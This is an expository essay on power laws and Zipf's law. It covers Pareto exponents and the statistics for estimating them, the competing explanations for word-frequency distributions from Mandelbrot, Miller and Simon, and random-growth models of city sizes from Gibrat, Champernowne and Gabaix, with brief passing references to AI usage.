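# Power laws and Zipf's law in economics: how differences, choices and chance produce heavy tails, and what they say about concentrated AI usage

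## What a power law is and how to recognise one

A power law is a regular pattern of extreme inequality in size. City populations, firm sizes, large incomes and word frequencies all come close to it. In each, a few units hold much of the total, and no single size is typical. Human heights vary much less. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, the physicist Newman notes that the tallest man in the Guinness records stood 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. For American towns and cities in 2000 the ratio was at least 150,000, since New York had 8 million people and Duffield, Virginia, had 52. An average sums up heights well, but the average population of an American city, town or village in 2000, 8,226, gives little idea of the size of either New York or Duffield.

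Such quantities have a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are far more common than under a bell curve. Economists have considered three kinds of cause. Units may differ in some lasting way, as people differ in talent and firms in productivity. People's choices may magnify small differences, as when most buyers pick the slightly better product. Or units that began alike may drift far apart after years of random gains and losses. Most real explanations combine these causes, and it is hard to find out which one matters most. This is an old question about cities and fortunes, and it also applies to the use of AI models, which is also uneven across tasks, users and places.

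### The Pareto distribution and its exponent

A quantity X follows a power law, or Pareto distribution, if the chance that it exceeds x falls as a power of x:

P(X > x) = (x_min / x)^ζ, for all x above a cutoff x_min.

The number ζ (zeta) is the Pareto exponent. Each doubling of x divides the number of units above x by 2^ζ. At ζ = 1, half as many cities have more than two million people as have more than one million, and a quarter as many have more than four million. At ζ = 3, each doubling leaves an eighth of the units. A lower exponent therefore means a heavier tail and more inequality.

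A doubling has the same effect wherever it starts and whatever the unit of measurement. Newman proves that no other distribution has this property, which is why physicists also call power laws "scale-free". In a bell curve, by contrast, each further step out is rarer than the last by a growing factor. Daily stock returns follow a power law with ζ near 3, so a move of ten standard deviations is about 125 times rarer than a move of two. If they followed a bell curve, it would be about 10^22 times rarer (Gabaix 2016, *Power Laws in Economics*).

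In the 1890s the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto found the pattern in figures on income and wealth. Among the rich, the number of people with more than x was proportional to 1/x^ζ. Gabaix credits Pareto with the first power law documented in economics or any other social science, and puts the exponent in modern data between 1.5 and 3 for income and around 1.5 for wealth. Pareto's law covered only the wealthiest part of the population, as *The Gompertz-Zipf city size distribution and urban allometry* (2026) notes, and nearly every power law since has needed a similar cutoff. The physicist Felix Auerbach saw a similar regularity in German city populations early in the twentieth century, according to *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024). The linguist George Kingsley Zipf later gathered so many examples that the most famous case is named after him.

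Zipf's law is a power law with ζ = 1. The second-largest unit is then about half the size of the largest, the third about a third, and the unit of rank r about 1/r. Newman uses "Zipf's law" for any power law, and some writers on cities use it for city sizes whatever the exponent. The narrow meaning is more useful because an exponent of exactly 1 is surprising and needs its own explanation.

The standard picture is the rank–size plot. Order the units from largest to smallest and number them. The rank of a unit is then the count of units at least as large as it is, so rank is proportional to P(X ≥ x), and taking logarithms gives

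log(rank) = constant − ζ log(size).

On a plot of log rank (vertical axis) against log size (horizontal axis), a power law is a straight line of slope −ζ. If the axes are swapped, the slope is −1/ζ. Gabaix ranked the 184 American metropolitan areas that had more than 250,000 people in 2010 and found a slope of −1.03, very close to the −1 of Zipf's law.

Physicists often work instead with the density, the relative number of units at each size, which falls as 1/x^(ζ+1) and has a slope of −(ζ + 1) on logarithmic axes. They usually report α = ζ + 1, so an α of 2.3 in a physics journal is the same result as a ζ of 1.3 in an economics journal.

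### What the exponent implies

The exponent ζ determines whether the distribution has a finite mean and variance. The mean is the sum, over all sizes, of size times density. That product falls as 1/x^ζ, so the sum is finite only if ζ is above 1, in which case the mean is x_min · ζ/(ζ − 1). The variance involves the square of size, so it is finite only if ζ is above 2.

When a power law has an infinite average, any actual data set drawn from it still has a finite average, but an unstable one. A single new unit can be large enough to shift it, and a second sample may give a very different figure. The largest of n draws grows roughly as n^(1/ζ), so at ζ = 1, ten times as many draws tend to produce a maximum ten times as large.

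Top shares follow from two short steps. The unit that sits at the boundary of the largest fraction p has size x_min · p^(−1/ζ). All units above a size x together hold a share (x/x_min)^(1−ζ) of the total. Putting the boundary size into the second expression gives

share of the largest fraction p = p^(1 − 1/ζ), for ζ above 1.

The same curve, which plots the top share against p from p = 0 to p = 1, also gives the Gini coefficient, which is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal. The area under the curve is ζ/(2ζ − 1) and the area under the diagonal is one half, so the Gini coefficient is 1/(2ζ − 1).

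| Pareto exponent ζ | Share of top 1% | Share of top 20% | Gini coefficient | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 34% | 0.20 | finite |
| 2 | 10% | 45% | 0.33 | infinite |
| 1.5 | 22% | 58% | 0.50 | infinite |
| 1.16 | 53% | 80% | 0.76 | infinite |
| 1.06 | 77% | 91% | 0.89 | infinite |

The "80/20 rule", in which 20% of the units hold 80% of the total, corresponds to an exponent of about 1.16. Shares are very sensitive to the exponent when it is close to 1. A fall from 1.16 to 1.06 adds 24 points to the share of the top 1%, more than a fall from 3 to 1.5 does. An error of 0.1 in an estimated exponent therefore matters much more near 1 than at 3, so anyone who has the full data should compute the top share directly rather than infer it from a fitted line.

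The formula fails at ζ = 1 because the mean is infinite, and the top share then depends on the number of units. Suppose 1,000 units have sizes in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The largest ten, which are the top 1%, hold 39% of the total. With a million units following the same pattern, the top 1% hold 68%. Top shares are therefore a poor basis for comparing a short list with a long one.

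### Three rules that produce heavy tails

Much of the theory of heavy tails rests on three pieces of algebra. They concern powers, exponentials and products.

If X is Pareto with exponent ζ, then X^a is Pareto with exponent ζ/a for any positive a. *Power Laws in Economics and Finance* (Gabaix, 2009) proves this by noting that X^a exceeds x exactly when X exceeds x^(1/a), which has a probability proportional to 1/x^(ζ/a). The tail gets heavier when a is above 1 and lighter when a is below 1. For example, if sales rise with the square of a product's quality, and quality is Pareto with an exponent of 3, then sales have an exponent of 1.5. The top 1% of products by quality then have 5% of total quality but 22% of sales.

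The power a is what economists call an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. When choices or a market link two quantities with a constant elasticity, a power law in one becomes a power law in the other with a different exponent, which is called the transfer of a power law. Transfer is robust to noise, because multiplying a Pareto quantity by an independent random variable with a thinner tail, or adding such a variable to it, doesn't change the exponent. But a transfer needs a power law to start from, so an account that relies on transfer alone doesn't explain where the original power law came from.

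Exponentiating a quantity that has no heavy tail can produce a power law. A quantity X is exponentially distributed with rate λ if P(X > x) = e^(−λx). Waiting times follow this distribution when the event has the same chance of happening at every moment, and the distribution has no heavy tail. If size is e^(gX), with g positive, then size exceeds y exactly when X exceeds (ln y)/g, which has probability y^(−λ/g). Size therefore follows a Pareto distribution with exponent λ/g.

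The simplest application treats X as a lifetime. Suppose every firm starts at the same size, grows at 5% a year, and faces a constant 6% annual rate of closure. Firm sizes at closure then follow a power law with exponent 0.06/0.05, or 1.2, even though the firms differ only in how long they last, which is due to chance. Newman reports that Reed and Hughes proposed variations on this mechanism for incomes and cities.

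The same algebra works if X is ability, provided that ability is exponentially distributed and output grows exponentially with it. Luck then plays no part, and the tail comes from lasting differences in ability that the exponential relationship magnifies. Both explanations produce identical tails, so a researcher who sees only the sizes cannot tell them apart.

The main alternative to the power law is the lognormal distribution, which describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve. A quantity tends towards this distribution when it is the product of many independent random factors, such as the yearly returns on an investment. Its logarithm is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and by the central limit theorem such a sum tends to a bell curve so long as the terms have finite variances and no small group of them dominates.

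A lognormal is not a power law, because its density on logarithmic axes is a parabola rather than a straight line. Its mean and variance are also always finite. But the parabola can bend so slightly that it looks straight. If the logarithm of size has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the curve at size x has the same slope as a power law with exponent (ln x − μ)/σ². The larger σ is, the more slowly this local exponent changes with size. Newman considers a product of 100 factors, each of which typically moves the result up or down by a factor of about 2.7. Then σ is 10, and the local exponent shifts by only 0.09 across a ten-thousandfold range of sizes, which is too little to see by eye.

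Random growth that compounds can also produce a true power law if units cannot shrink below a minimum size. This minimum is central to the random-growth models of cities.

### Telling a power law from its rivals

A power law gives a roughly straight line on a rank–size plot, but so do some other distributions. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) drew 100 values each from a power-law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, keeping only values above a common cutoff. All three samples looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes.

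A high R², the share of the variation that the fitted line explains, adds very little evidence for a power law. Ranking puts the points in descending order, so a line is almost guaranteed to fit them well. Clauset and colleagues observe that a low R² would be evidence against a power law, but researchers rarely see one, whatever the true distribution.

Ranking also makes the standard errors that statistical software reports too small. The usual formula assumes that the points on the plot are independent, but neighbouring points depend on nearly the same data. Gabaix and Ibragimov (2009), in *RANK-1/2*, simulated samples of 50 values from an exact power law with ζ = 1. Ordinary regression of log rank on log size gave an average estimate of 0.924, a downward bias. The reported standard error was 0.024, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.185 across samples. A test using the reported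 standard error would therefore often reject the correct exponent.

Their remedy is to subtract one half from each rank before taking the logarithm:

ln(rank − 1/2) = a − b ln(size).

The slope b estimates ζ, and its standard error is approximately b√(2/n), where n is the number of units in the regression. In the same simulation, the average estimate became 1.011, and the formula gave a standard error of 0.202, close to the estimates' true spread of 0.199. Subtracting 1/2 from each rank matters mostly at the top of the list, where it turns rank 1 into 0.5, and barely changes rank 100. The correction is one half because the logarithms of ranked Pareto values are spaced, on average, according to the sums 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which ln(rank − 1/2) follows more closely than ln(rank) does.

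For 135 American metropolitan areas in 1991, Gabaix's 2009 review gives an uncorrected exponent of 1.005 with a printed standard error of 0.014. The corrected exponent is 1.05, with a proper standard error of about 0.12. The data still agree with Zipf's law, but the estimate is far less precise than it first appeared.

The Hill estimator does without the plot. It uses the exponential rule in reverse: if X is Pareto above x_min, then ln(X/x_min) is exponential with rate ζ, and its average is 1/ζ. So one takes the average of those logarithms and inverts it:

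estimate of ζ = n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min).

Here n counts only the units above the cutoff. The formula gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, the exponent that makes the observed data most probable. Its standard error is about ζ/√n, which is 0.10 with 100 units and ζ = 1, compared with 0.14 for the corrected regression. Newman tested the method on a million random numbers with a true α of 2.5 and obtained 2.500, while fitting a straight line to the histogram had given 2.26. According to Gabaix, though, the regression usually works better when the data depart somewhat from a power law.

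Either method needs a cutoff, and the estimated exponent can depend on it. A cutoff that is too low biases the estimate by including units that don't follow the power law, while one that is too high leaves few units and makes the estimate noisy. Gabaix reports that there is no consensus on how to choose the cutoff, and that most applied researchers judge by eye or take a fixed slice, such as the top 5%. Clauset and colleagues instead fit a power law to the data above each possible cutoff and measure the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). They choose the cutoff with the smallest such gap. In their simulations this worked well with about 1,000 or more units above the cutoff, which many economic data sets don't have.

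The exponent estimated for American cities depends on the cutoff and on how a city is defined. Clauset and colleagues started from 19,447 places in the 2000 census. They used their rule to set the cutoff near 52,000 residents, which left about 580 places, and estimated an exponent of 1.37. That is well above the 1.03 that Gabaix found for metropolitan areas a decade later. The cutoffs differ, and a legal city boundary can also split one large agglomeration into several smaller places, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

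One can fit a power law to any data, so an estimated exponent is no evidence that the power law is right. To test the fit, Clauset and colleagues generate many artificial data sets from the fitted power law, refit each one, and measure how far it lies from its own best fit. They reject the power law if a tenth or fewer of the artificial data sets lie farther from their fits than the real data do from theirs.

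A lognormal might also pass that test, so the last step is to compare the two distributions directly. The likelihood of a distribution is the probability, or probability density, of the observed data under it. The comparison fits both distributions above the same cutoff and takes the logarithm of the ratio of the power law's likelihood to the lognormal's. A positive value favours the power law and a negative value the lognormal. A further calculation gives the chance of a value at least that far from zero if the two fitted equally well. When that chance is large, the result is undecided, and the ability to detect this is the procedure's main advantage over looking for a straight line on a plot.

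Clauset and colleagues applied these tests to 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws. Seventeen passed the test of fit. Only one, the frequencies of words in *Moby Dick*, was convincing, meaning that the power law fitted well and no rival was a serious contender. City populations passed comfortably, but a lognormal fitted them almost equally well. The fortunes of the 400 richest Americans failed, although the lognormal did not do clearly better. Clauset and colleagues could rule out the lognormal for only one data set, the sizes of files that computer users had requested over the web. They doubt that any test could separate the two distributions without an extremely large sample. The same difficulty applies to counts of AI conversations per work task.

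Gabaix argues that testing whether a power law fits perfectly is not worthwhile, because with enough data one can reject any theory that is not a tautology. He thinks it is better to ask how well a power law fits, and he quotes the trade economists Leamer and Levinsohn's advice to "estimate, don't test". A lognormal has an extra parameter for curvature, so he thinks its slightly better fit is unimpressive and may distract from the main regularity.

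Clauset and colleagues concede that an engineer who plans network capacity may need to know only that the tail is heavy. They think the exact form matters for working out the mechanism and for predicting beyond the observed range, where curves that agree on all the existing data can give very different odds of a still larger event.

These tests provide limited evidence about the mechanism behind a distribution. A clearly better fit for the lognormal would count against a simple model of growth with a floor, and a clearly better fit for the power law would count against pure compounding without a floor, but the difference is rarely clear. Even a perfect power law would fit explanations based on lifetimes and on ability equally well, since both imply the same distribution of sizes. To choose between them, a researcher needs other measurements, such as how fast large and small units grow, how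 strongly buyers respond to quality, or how much ability varies before any market has acted on it.

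## Word frequencies: least effort or chance

Zipf's law takes its name from work on word frequencies. In the Brown Corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times, "of" 36,411 times and "and" 28,852 times. If Zipf's law held exactly, the second word would occur half as often as the first, or 34,986 times, and the third a third as often, or 23,324 times. "Of" is close to its predicted count, while "and" occurs about a quarter more often than predicted. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Re-inventing Willis*, credit the French stenographer Jean-Baptiste Estoup with finding the pattern before 1916, about two decades before Zipf.

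Linguists usually report the slope of frequency against rank, B = 1/ζ, where the frequency of the word of rank r is proportional to 1/r^B. *On the class of coding optimality of human languages* (Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2025) cites estimates of B for a varied sample of languages, which average 1.13 and range from 0.765 in Thai to 1.442 in Korean.

The straight line is only a first approximation. *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts* tested 31,075 individual texts against three versions of the law. Only about 15% fitted one version well, but nearly half fitted another, slightly different version. In the Gutenberg collection of books, according to *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws*, the slope is near 1 for common words and steepens to more than 2 for rare ones. Theories therefore need to explain a rough regularity, with an exponent near 1 for the more common words.

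### Least effort

Zipf's explanation was that people avoid unnecessary work. Speakers would find it easiest to use a few words for everything, while hearers would prefer a separate word for each meaning. Zipf thought that a compromise between them would leave a few very common words and many rare ones. He argued this in prose and did not derive the exponent. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot derived it in 1953 by treating language as a code that should carry as much information as possible for the effort it takes.

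The derivation starts with the cost of a word, which Mandelbrot took to be its length. An alphabet of M letters gives M strings of one letter, M² of two letters and so on. An economical language assigns the shortest strings to the most frequent words. Words of up to L letters then fill roughly the first M^L ranks, so the length of the word at rank r is roughly ln r / ln M. With 26 letters, the word of rank 10,000 needs only three. A more careful count gives

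cost of word r = constant + ln(r + q) / ln M,

where q is a small number that matters only for the first few ranks.

Mandelbrot measured information by the entropy H = −Σ p_r ln p_r, where p_r is the probability of the word of rank r. Entropy is zero if one word makes up the whole text and highest if all words are equally common. Saving effort conflicts with conveying information, because repeating the shortest word takes little effort but conveys nothing, while using all words equally often conveys the most but requires many long ones.

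The best compromise minimises the average cost, Σ p_r c_r, for a given H, where c_r is the cost of word r and the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each p_r to zero gives

c_r + θ(ln p_r + 1) + μ = 0.

Here θ is the extra cost of one more unit of information, and μ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up. Solving for p_r shows that probability falls exponentially with cost: p_r is proportional to e^(−c_r/θ). Since cost rises with the logarithm of rank, the exponential and the logarithm cancel and leave a power:

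p_r ∝ (r + q)^(−B), with B = 1/(θ ln M).

The value of B still depends on how much information the language has to carry. Mandelbrot fixed that amount by minimising the cost per unit of information, which makes θ equal to the average cost divided by H. B then depends on what counts as a cost. Dodds (2020), in *Mechanisms for Generating Power-Law Size Distributions, Part 4*, leaves out the fixed cost of the space after each word, makes cost proportional to ln(r + 1), and gets a B of 1.73, far above the figure for any language in the sample. Dodds finds the argument unconvincing for this reason. The linguist A. S. C. Ross had already objected to the premise in the discussion printed with Mandelbrot's paper. Ross saw no evidence that languages evolve in any particular direction, and thought that they develop more or less at random.

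### Random typing

In 1957 the psychologist George Miller obtained the same curve without appealing to efficiency. In his model, a monkey hits typewriter keys at random. Each keystroke is a space with probability s, and otherwise one of M equally likely letters. A "word" is any string of letters between two spaces.

Each letter has probability (1 − s)/M, so a particular word of L letters has probability s((1 − s)/M)^L. An extra letter makes a word less likely by the factor (1 − s)/M, but it also multiplies the number of possible words by M. Words of L letters therefore have ranks of around M^L, and L is roughly ln r / ln M. Substituting this for L gives

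p_r ∝ ((1 − s)/M)^(ln r / ln M) = r^(−B), with B = 1 − ln(1 − s)/ln M.

Miller took M = 26 and s = 0.18 from English. Since ln 0.82 is −0.198 and ln 26 is 3.258, B is 1.06. B is close to 1 because, as words get longer, the number of possible words grows almost as fast as the probability of each one falls. With an alphabet of two letters and the same s, B would be 1.29.

*Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) treats the random typing model as a kind of null hypothesis. If random typing is enough to produce Zipf's law, the law contains no information about language.

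Miller believed this explanation differed from Mandelbrot's, but Simkin and Roychowdhury show that the two are the same model. In Mandelbrot's optimum, each extra letter reduces a word's probability by a constant factor, as it does for the monkey. The two agree because predictable patterns waste symbols, so the most economical text looks random. If a space takes as much effort as a letter, all 27 symbols should be equally common, which gives a B of 1.01. Miller's s of 0.18 is the optimum if a space takes about half as much effort as a letter. Mandelbrot himself called the two variants "fully equivalent mathematically", in a remark that *Zipf's Law and Avoidance of Excessive Synonymy* (2007) quotes.

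Researchers still disagree about what the equivalence means. Ferrer-i-Cancho argues that random typing cannot show that Zipf's law arises without optimisation, because the shortest words it produces are also the most frequent, which makes it an optimal code. *Optimal coding and the origins of Zipfian laws* (2019) makes the same case against Wentian Li, who wrote in 1998 that a random process can appear to save effort without having any purpose. Li seems to be right about the cause. Random typing produces an efficient code even though nobody is trying to save effort, so a code's efficiency is weak evidence that speakers' choices produced it.

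### Repeating earlier words

In *On a class of skew distribution functions* (1955), the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon ignored the length of words. He had noticed similar curves for words, scientists' publications, cities, incomes and biological genera. Because these have so little in common, he looked for a shared probability mechanism.

The mechanism adds words to a text one at a time. The next word is new with probability α. Otherwise the mechanism copies a word from a random place earlier in the text, so each old word's chance of being chosen is proportional to how often it has already occurred.

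After N words, a word with K uses gains (1 − α)K/N uses, on average, at the next step. That is the same percentage growth for every word, so a word that first appeared at position i has about (N/i)^(1−α) uses by position N. To have more than K uses, it must have appeared before position N/K^(1/(1−α)). New words arrive at a steady rate, so the share of distinct words with more than K uses is

P(uses > K) ≈ 1/K^(1/(1−α)).

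This is a power law with ζ = 1/(1 − α), or equivalently B = 1 − α. The shortcut leaves out random differences in frequency between words of the same age, but the full solution has the same exponent. If one word in ten is new, ζ is 1.11 and B is 0.9.

In Simon's process, a word's only advantage is an early start. That is hard to accept for a single book, because "the" is near the top in almost every long English text, whichever words come first. Lasting differences in how useful words are must explain much of the ranking. Simon's process is more plausible as an account of how words spread through a whole language over generations, but we can't test that with a frequency count from one book.

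A constant α is also unrealistic, since new words become rarer as a text goes on. *Moby Dick* has 17,190 distinct words among 218,522, an average rate of 0.08, but the rate is higher in the first chapters than in the last. Simon also solved a version in which α falls in proportion to 1/N^γ, where N is the text's length. B is then 1/(1 − γ), which is above 1. With a constant α, B is always below 1, and matching Thai would require nearly every fourth word to be new. Random typing with equally likely letters always gives a B of at least 1. Real languages have values of B both above and below 1, so neither the constant-α model nor random typing covers them all.

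### Which explanation is right?

Mandelbrot attacked Simon's model in 1959, and by the end of 1961 the two had published six papers against each other in the journal *Information and Control*. Dodds quotes Mandelbrot dismissing most of one reply as "irrelevant" and Simon calling new objections "invalid", like the earlier ones. They disagreed partly over whether the exponent is above or below 1. Mitzenmacher (2001) reports in *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* that economists side with Simon, perhaps partly because Simon's process needs no alphabet and so also applies to cities and incomes.

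For a long time few people checked random typing against actual books. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg (2010), in *Random Texts Do Not Exhibit the Real Zipf's Law-Like Rank Distribution*, took ten English texts, including *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, and generated random texts with the same number of words. Some used equally likely letters, and others used the letter frequencies of the original text. They compared each real text with its random versions on vocabulary size, average rank and spread of ranks. They rejected random typing in every comparison, as even the closest real value was about 37 standard deviations from the average of the random texts.

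The curves also have different shapes. With equally likely letters, all words of the same length have the same probability, so the random curve descends in steps, while the real one is smooth. Unequal letter frequencies smooth out the steps, but the curves still don't match. Word lengths differ too. With s at 0.18 and no empty words, 18% of the monkey's words would have one letter, making that the most common length, whereas English has only "a" and "I". Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg tried a limited range of settings and concede that others might fit better. But their result counts against Mandelbrot as well as Miller, because the strict optimum for letters that take equal effort has the same steps.

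One objection to random typing as an explanation is that writers take whole words from memory instead of assembling them letter by letter. *Zipf Distributions from Two-Stage Symbolic Processes* (2025) responds by adding a random filter that accepts a tiny fraction of the randomly typed strings as words. Many such filters preserve the power law among rarer words and flatten the curve for the most common ones, as in real texts. The paper concludes that Zipf's law does not come from optimisation, but its proof shows only that optimisation isn't necessary to produce the law.

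Other recent work also starts from structure and chance. *The Morphemic Origin of Zipf's Law* (2025) examines whether combining prefixes, roots and suffixes could produce Zipf's law without any role for meaning or efficiency. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) derives the law from randomly generated grammars. The exponent in this model changes slowly with frequency, which fits real texts better than a constant exponent does.

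Ferrer-i-Cancho's 2025 paper defends the opposite view, that Zipf's law comes from pressure to shorten messages. Such pressure would make more frequent words shorter, and they do tend to be shorter in 986 languages. Mandelbrot had assumed a perfectly efficient code, but words in such a code would be only 30% to 40% as long as real words, depending on whether the boundaries between words must be recoverable without spaces. Ferrer-i-Cancho proves that Zipf's law can arise without a perfectly efficient code, as long as word length rises linearly with both the logarithm of rank and the logarithm of 1/p_r, where p_r is the probability of the word with rank r.

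So far the evidence for both relations comes from Catalan, Spanish and English. Random typing also satisfies them, so they cannot distinguish compression from chance. A comparison with animals may be more informative. The calls of warbling vireos follow an exponential distribution rather than a power law. Random typing would produce that only with a one-letter alphabet, whereas weak pressure to compress would be a natural explanation. But Ferrer-i-Cancho admits that the distribution could also arise because researchers divided the calls into the wrong units.

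*Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* distinguishes growth models, which describe how the law emerges, from optimisation models, which explain why it exists. This distinction accounts for some of the disagreement. Both kinds of model could be true of the same language if speakers repeat what they hear and also prefer short words. In the 2016 survey, Gabaix considers random growth the simplest explanation but says the law might reflect an "optimal" organisation of mental categories, and he leaves the question open.

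The curve alone cannot identify the cause, but measuring growth directly can narrow the possibilities. Dodds describes two such studies, neither about words. For the World Wide Web in 1999, Simon's model, given the rate at which new pages appeared, predicts a ζ of about 1.1 for the number of links to a page, and separate counts of links gave almost the same figure. In Debian, a collection of open-source software, the number of packages that depended on a given package grew roughly in proportion to its existing size. A similar test for words would check whether past use raises future use among words that are equally short and useful.

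## City sizes: random growth and the choice of where to live

Censuses record cities' growth as well as their size, so economists can check a theory of city sizes against growth itself, which is hard to do for words. City sizes fit Zipf's law less tightly than they first appear to. The line that Gabaix fitted to American metropolitan areas in 2010 has a slope of −1.03 and an R² of 0.98. Ordinary regression gives the slope a standard error of 0.01, which would rule out an exponent of exactly 1, but the corrected standard error is 0.11, so the exponent could lie anywhere from about 0.82 to 1.24.

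Comparing the two largest cities is even less informative. Gabaix, in *Zipf's Law for Cities* (1999), shows that if sizes follow Zipf's law exactly, the ratio of the second-largest city to the largest averages one half, with a standard deviation of 0.29. Every ratio between 0 and 1 is then equally likely, so a country whose two largest cities are nearly the same size does not contradict the law.

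Exponents vary widely across countries. *Zipf's Law for Cities* (Soo, 2004) estimated them for 73 countries. Ordinary regression gave values from 0.73 in Guatemala, where one or two large cities dominate, to 1.72 in Kuwait, with a mean of 1.11. Soo rejected Zipf's law in 53 countries using these estimates, but their standard errors were much too small. The Hill estimator, which has sounder standard errors, still led to rejection in 30 countries, when chance alone would produce about four. The exponent was above 1 in 24 of those 30, so in most of the exceptions, cities were more equal in size than Zipf's law implies.

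Part of this depends on where officials draw city boundaries. Soo also had figures for agglomerations, which include the suburbs, in 26 countries, and their mean exponent was only 0.87. Counting suburbs makes the distribution more unequal because they add proportionally more people to the largest cities.

*MetaZipf. A dynamic meta-analysis of city size distributions* (Cottineau, 2017) collected 1,962 published estimates of the exponent from 86 studies. Expressed as slopes of log size on log rank, or 1/ζ, they average 1.025 with a standard deviation of 0.282. The range within one standard deviation of the average corresponds to ζ between about 0.77 and 1.35. With 100 cities per estimate, sampling error would account for only about half of that standard deviation. Cottineau attributes around 40% of the variation to technical choices, chiefly how a city is defined, and concludes that "no iron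 Zipf's law exists for cities". *Zipf's law and city size distribution* reports that an earlier meta-analysis of 29 studies, by Nitsch, found an average ζ significantly above 1. A theory of city sizes thus has to explain why exponents cluster around 1 and allow for large differences between countries.

### How random growth leads to an exponent of 1

The best-known explanation starts from Gibrat's law, which the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931. Under this law, a city's percentage growth does not depend on its size, so large and small cities have the same average growth rate and the same variance. Growth may still depend on other things, such as a city's main industry.

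Let S be a city's relative size, meaning its population divided by the average population of all cities. Let γ be the factor by which S changes over one period, so that

S_(t+1) = γ S_t.

A γ of 1.1 means the city grew 10% more than cities in general. Under Gibrat's law, γ is a random number drawn from the same distribution for every city.

Gibrat's law alone makes city sizes lognormal rather than power-law distributed. A city's size is its starting size times a long product of random growth factors, so the variance of ln S rises by the same amount every period without limit. Since the average of S has to stay at 1, the typical city keeps shrinking relative to a few very large ones. In a lognormal with a mean of 1 and a log variance of V, the median is e^(−V/2). Gabaix puts the variance of city growth at roughly 0.1 per decade. If all cities started at the same size, the median city would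 have 61% of the average population after a century, and less than 1% after a thousand years.

A steady distribution needs something that stops small cities from shrinking towards nothing. The simplest way to model this is a floor, S_min, below which relative size cannot fall. Gabaix suggests in the 2009 review that the floor might stand for low rents, which attract people to small cities and make them grow faster.

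Suppose, then, that the distribution has settled down. Write G(x) for the share of cities with a relative size above x. A city will be above x next period if its present size is above x/γ, so

G(x) = E[G(x/γ)],

where E is the average over all possible values of γ. Now try a power law, G(x) = k/x^ζ. The right-hand side becomes k E[γ^ζ]/x^ζ, and the two sides agree only if

E[γ^ζ] = 1.

Gabaix calls this Champernowne's equation, after the economist David Champernowne, who derived it in his 1937 doctoral dissertation. The equation links the exponent of the distribution to the growth of individual cities.

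Relative sizes average 1 in every period, so if the floor affects hardly any cities, the average growth factor E[γ] must also be 1. This is Champernowne's equation, E[γ^ζ] = 1, with ζ = 1. The equation also holds at ζ = 0, which does not describe a distribution, and there is no third solution because E[γ^ζ] is a convex function of ζ. The steady state therefore follows Zipf's law, whatever the distribution of γ.

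Gabaix illustrates the result with cities that can only double or halve. For relative size to stay constant on average, a city must double with probability 1/3 and halve with probability 2/3, since 2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1. Suppose there are 1,200 cities of 50,000 people, 600 of 100,000 and 300 of 200,000. In the next period all 600 middle-sized cities double or halve, so they leave their size class. A third of the 1,200 smaller cities, or 400, double and enter the class, and two-thirds of the 300 larger ones, or 200, halve and enter it, so it again has 600 cities. The number stays the same because each doubling of size halves the number of cities, as Zipf's law requires.

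With a floor of noticeable height, the exponent is a little above 1. Cities at the floor can rise but not fall, so they grow faster than average, and all the others must on average lose ground. For those others E[γ] is below 1, and the ζ that solves Champernowne's equation is then above 1. Its exact value follows from the mean of a Pareto distribution, S_min · ζ/(ζ − 1). Setting this equal to the average city size S̄ and solving for ζ gives

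ζ = 1/(1 − S_min/S̄).

If the smallest possible city has 20% of the average city's population, ζ is 1.25. If it has 1%, ζ is 1.01. With an unlimited number of cities, the largest 1% of cities would hold 40% of the urban population in the first case and 95% in the second.

Gabaix warns against using this formula on real data, because the smallest cities do not follow the same power law as the large ones. But the formula does show what the exponent depends on. Transport costs, industries and wages affect the exponent only through the floor. The exponent is near 1 because the average relative size is fixed and the floor is low. Lowering the floor makes city sizes more unequal and brings the exponent closer to 1, but the exponent must stay above 1 for the average to be finite.

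The result also holds under some changes to the set-up. Regions may have different growth rates, as long as Gibrat's law holds within each. New cities may appear, as long as their number grows no faster than existing cities do. Simon's process, when applied to cities, requires their number to grow faster than existing cities, which Gabaix considers historically false. Convergence takes less than a century in Gabaix's simulations at a variance of 0.1 per decade, but it would take several centuries at the much lower variances measured in France and Japan.

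### Where people's choices come in

The derivation assumes proportional growth. *Emergent Cities* (2020) objects that random-growth models do not explain the behaviour behind it, and cites a review saying that they "seek to generate rather than explain the regularity". That behaviour matters because a city grows mainly when people decide to move there.

Gabaix's 1999 paper has a small model of that decision. Each young worker chooses a city once and then stays, because moving is expensive. A worker in city i earns a wage w_i and enjoys amenities a_i, such as good schools, low taxes or clean air, and the value of living there is a_i × w_i. Amenities change at random from one period to the next. If one city offered a better combination than the others, newcomers would flock to it and drive down its wage until the advantage was gone. In equilibrium, therefore,

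a_i w_i = u

for every city, where u is the same everywhere.

Production has constant returns to scale, so doubling both the established residents and the newcomers doubles output. The newcomers' wage then depends only on the number of newcomers per established resident, n, and falls as n rises. Newcomers accept a lower wage in a city with better amenities, so such a city takes in more of them per established resident. A city's growth rate is n minus the death rate. Since n depends on the city's amenities, a_i, but not on its size, the growth rate doesn't depend on size either, which is Gibrat's law.

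Suppose that wages fall by 1% for every 3% rise in n. A city whose amenities improve by 10% then attracts about 33% more newcomers, whether it has 50,000 residents or five million. If workers were more sensitive to amenities, or if wages fell more slowly, the response would be larger and cities would change rank more often, but ζ would still be close to 1. In this model, people's choices turn local shocks into proportional growth but have almost no effect on the exponent. In the transfer of a power law, by contrast, the elasticity of people's choices changes the exponent directly.

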